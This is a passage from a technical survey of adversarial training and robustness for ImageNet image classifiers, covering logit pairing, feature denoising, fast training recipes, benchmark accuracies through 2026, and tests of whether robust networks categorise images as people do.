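Targeted attacks are easier to resist than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack can push the image towards whichever of the 999 wrong classes is closest, while a targeted attack must reach a particular class that may look nothing like the image. A network that withstands attacks with randomly chosen targets may therefore still fail against untargeted ones.

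Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 in the original test program lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps at the same ε, targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

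Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why the shorter test had missed this. The loss surface near an image was sometimes bumpier than on an undefended network, so attacks still succeeded but needed more steps. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the training departed from the min-max objective in two ways. The training loss still included clean images, and the training attack lowered the loss for a wrong class instead of raising it for the right one. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) made a similar criticism.

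Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said that their published figures came from unreleased networks. Nobody therefore tested the 27.9% figure directly, but a ten-step attack is too weak to support it.

### Feature denoising

Later in 2018, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, by Xie, Wu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook, reported results that held up under much longer attacks. The team noticed that a perturbation barely visible in the pixels grows as it passes through a network. In the middle layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, attacked images caused strong activity in regions with no relevant content.

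They added blocks that average out some of this noise. At each position i in a layer, a block computes

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the layer's output at position j, f gives more weight to positions with similar outputs, and C normalises the weights. The block then passes the average through a small convolution and adds it to the original output, so that useful detail survives. Without this addition, training failed altogether.

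Training used only adversarial images, generated by PGD with 30 steps, random target classes and ε = 16. Over 110 epochs of ImageNet, this required about 4.4 billion forward passes and as many backward passes, compared with 141 million of each for ordinary training. Training a plain ResNet-152 this way took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

The table gives accuracy under targeted PGD at ε = 16, with random target classes.

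| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so a longer attack of this kind would probably not have lowered it much further. Most of the improvement came from the training. The plain ResNet-152 already scored 24.6 points above the 27.9% reported for logit pairing under ten steps, though it was a different and deeper network. The blocks added about three points, both with and without an attack. They made no significant difference in ordinary training, so extra size alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

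A contest later that year tested the method against 48 unknown black-box attacks at ε = 32, twice the training value. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. An entry based on Xie and colleagues' method won with 50.6%, ahead of 40.8% for the runner-up. Xie and colleagues also applied this rule to the denoiser that had won the 2017 contest with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Under only five attacks, it classified 0.04% of ImageNet validation images correctly.

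### Cheaper training and a smaller ε

Few groups had 128 graphics cards available. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four cards in 12 hours, using FGSM with a random start instead of a multi-step attack. They also borrowed methods from a fast-training competition, including lower-precision arithmetic, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and smaller images early in training. The training took about 49 card-hours, compared with more than 6,600 for the plain ResNet-152, though the cards and networks differed.

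They tested their network against untargeted PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, at a much smaller ε than in the earlier work. The table compares their network with one trained with the "free" method.

| Training | ε | Clean | Under attack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 |
| "Free", four repeats | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52 |
| One step, random start | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 |
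| "Free", four repeats | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52 |

The faster one-step method was about as robust but lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. To check that it had not just made weaknesses harder for attacks to find, Wong and colleagues used exact verification on small MNIST networks. After one-step training, 96.8% of test images were provably classified correctly under every perturbation up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. Exact verification is far too slow for ImageNet networks, so their robustness still has to be tested with attacks.

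Untargeted attacks at ε = 4/255 have since become the usual ImageNet test. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) calls them harder to defend against than the targeted attacks in Xie and Yuille's work, which used an ε of up to 16/255. A network that scores lower on the untargeted test, despite its smaller ε, is therefore not necessarily less robust.

### What raised robust accuracy after 2020

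Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, measured how much each part of the training recipe contributes. They used ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and replaced its first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with two ordinary convolutions. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. They tested with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, which succeeds if it causes any wrong answer.

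| Change | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, random initial weights, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Initial weights from a normally trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 epochs | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| Three attack steps instead of two | 72.7% | 50.2% |
| Network about three times as large, 250 epochs | 75.2% | 56.3% |

The recipe raised the small network's score by nearly 13 points, and switching to the larger network added another six. Heavy augmentation, such as mixing two pictures or erasing part of one, had made earlier adversarial training unstable. The augmentation worked here because training started from a network that could already classify clean images. When Singh and colleagues started from random weights, training failed.

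A newer architecture alone helped less. The standard ConvNeXt of this size reached 37.1% with the basic recipe, only slightly more than the 35.5% of an earlier ResNet-50 with a similar number of weights.

Using more attack steps in training made little difference. In a 50-epoch comparison, one step gave 46.4% and two gave 47.5%. A possible reason, suggested by Mądry and colleagues in 2017, is that at a small ε the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD. That would also explain why one-step training works at 4/255 on ImageNet but fails at larger values.

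Testing on larger images helped slightly. In a version of the large network trained with two steps, increasing the image width from 224 to 256 pixels raised accuracy under attack from 56.1% to 57.3%. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to alter at the same ε, but it also gives the network more detail.

The case for more data is weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues gained nothing by starting from a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* recounts that on CIFAR-10, however, robustness to white-box attacks rises with network size and the amount of synthetic training data. Robustness there levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

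### Robust accuracy by 2026

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. The best is Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million weights, which has 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network of the same size, has 78.8% and 60.1%. The margin of error is about three points because the test used 1,000 images.

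Both networks are on the RobustBench leaderboard, but 62.3% may not be the current record. Reznik and colleagues consulted the leaderboard in February 2025, and their list of four omits AdvXL, a family of adversarially trained networks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses AdvXL networks as image encoders, which process the pictures in a multimodal system.

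The next table lists the main ImageNet results. They do not form a single ranking, because both ε and the type of attack vary across them.

| Year | Network | ε | Test | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet with logit pairing, as released | 16/255 | Targeted, up to 1,000 steps | – | 0.6% |
| 2018 | ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 16 | Targeted, 2,000 steps | 65.3% | 42.6% |
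| 2020 | ResNet-50, one step with random start | 4/255 | Untargeted, 50 steps | 55.5% | 30.2% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-B with new first layer | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| By 2025 | Swin-L | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 79.7% | 62.3% |

With ε fixed at 4/255, robust accuracy has about doubled since 2020, and clean accuracy has risen by 24 points. But this ε is a quarter of the 16/255 that Kurakin and colleagues allowed in 2016.

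### Why protection remains partial

Even within the limit, AutoAttack lowers Swin-L's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, so the model misclassifies more than a fifth of the images it classifies correctly without the attack.

Robust networks also still make more mistakes on clean images. The denoising network classifies 65.3% of them correctly, compared with 79.1% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Better training methods have narrowed the gap, which averaged 8.5 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison.

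Protection also fades quickly above the training ε. Singh and colleagues attacked their large ConvNeXt, trained with two steps at 4/255, at several strengths.

| ε | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 66.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% |

Beyond ε = 4/255, the network loses 12 to 13 points of accuracy each time ε increases by 2/255. If the decline continued at that rate, accuracy would reach zero before ε = 13/255, well below the 2016 value.

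Training at a larger ε recovers only a little of the lost robust accuracy. After 25 more epochs at ε = 8/255, the large ConvNeXt reached 33.2% robust accuracy at that ε, while its clean accuracy fell to 71.7%. The largest network from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), trained at 8/255 from the start, reached 28.7%. The denoising ResNet-152 had scored 42.6% at 16/255, but only against attacks with randomly chosen target classes.

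### Other ways of measuring a small change

An L∞ limit allows a slight change to every pixel value, but an attacker could instead make larger changes to fewer values. Singh and colleagues tested such attacks with an L2 limit of 2 and an L1 limit of 75 (the sum of the absolute changes), both on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. All the networks in the table trained only on L∞ attacks at 4/255.

| Network | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
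|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| Small ConvNeXt, standard first layer | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| Small ConvNeXt, new first layer | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Large ConvNeXt, new first layer | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| Large vision transformer, new first layer | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 gives a total change of about 2,361. The L1 attacker is allowed only about 3% of that total but can concentrate it on fewer values, which reduces the large ConvNeXt's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy under the L∞ attack.

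L∞ accuracy, the usual benchmark, can miss large differences in robustness. Replacing the first layer of the small ConvNeXt raised L∞ accuracy by one point but raised the other two scores by about ten, and Singh and colleagues do not know why. The large transformer is slightly less robust than the large ConvNeXt on L∞ accuracy but clearly more robust on the other two scores.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) treat this as one of two trade-offs in adversarial training, alongside the loss of clean accuracy. Their method trains separate copies of a network on clean images, L∞ attacks and L2 attacks, so each copy can use training settings that suit its task. It repeatedly averages the copies' weights and, later in training, periodically restarts every copy from the average.

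Multi-step adversarial training already takes a lot of computation, and covering more kinds of attack or a larger ε would take more. By the k + 1 rule, 250 epochs with three attack steps take as much computation as 1,000 ordinary epochs, not counting the initial normal training. For the large ConvNeXt, going from two attack steps to three increased computation by a third and robust accuracy by 0.14 points.

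### Changes with no ε limit

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested whether more training data protects against changes with no size limit. It covered 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The changes were made without using the networks' gradients and included shifts in colour and brightness, coloured shapes laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the object.

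Ten times as much training data went with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the average attack success rate. But larger networks usually train on more data, so *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also fitted both factors together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights).

At a fixed network size, using ten times as much data reduced the success rate by only 0.46 points. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest would gain about two points.

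The choice of images may matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. A SigLIP2 network of almost the same size, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, did nearly as well. The two networks were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality.

Training on these changes protected mainly against similar ones. ResNet-50 networks trained on images with coloured shapes laid over them became more resistant to new shapes but not to new colours. In a separate test with ten easily distinguished classes, six people identified more than 93% of the images even with the strongest overlay. The best networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

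### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

Many image changes that people ignore also leave an adversarially trained network's classification unchanged, so the network and people might classify images similarly. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make robust networks disagree.

They took two of their four classifiers at a time and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one classifier confidently labeled, say, a lion and the other a race car. The search did not use gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The search produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

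The networks agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the networks stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

The average of about 50% follows from the design, since the two networks always gave opposite answers and a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other. No network did better than the rest. This is informative because, in a simulation where one network's predictions determined people's choices, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

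For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is smaller than in the first test but still substantial.

Adversarial training covers only small changes to photographs, and these pictures lie outside that range, so the disagreement doesn't contradict the networks' robust accuracy. But it suggests that raising robust accuracy further may not bring their categories closer to ours. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree significantly more with people.
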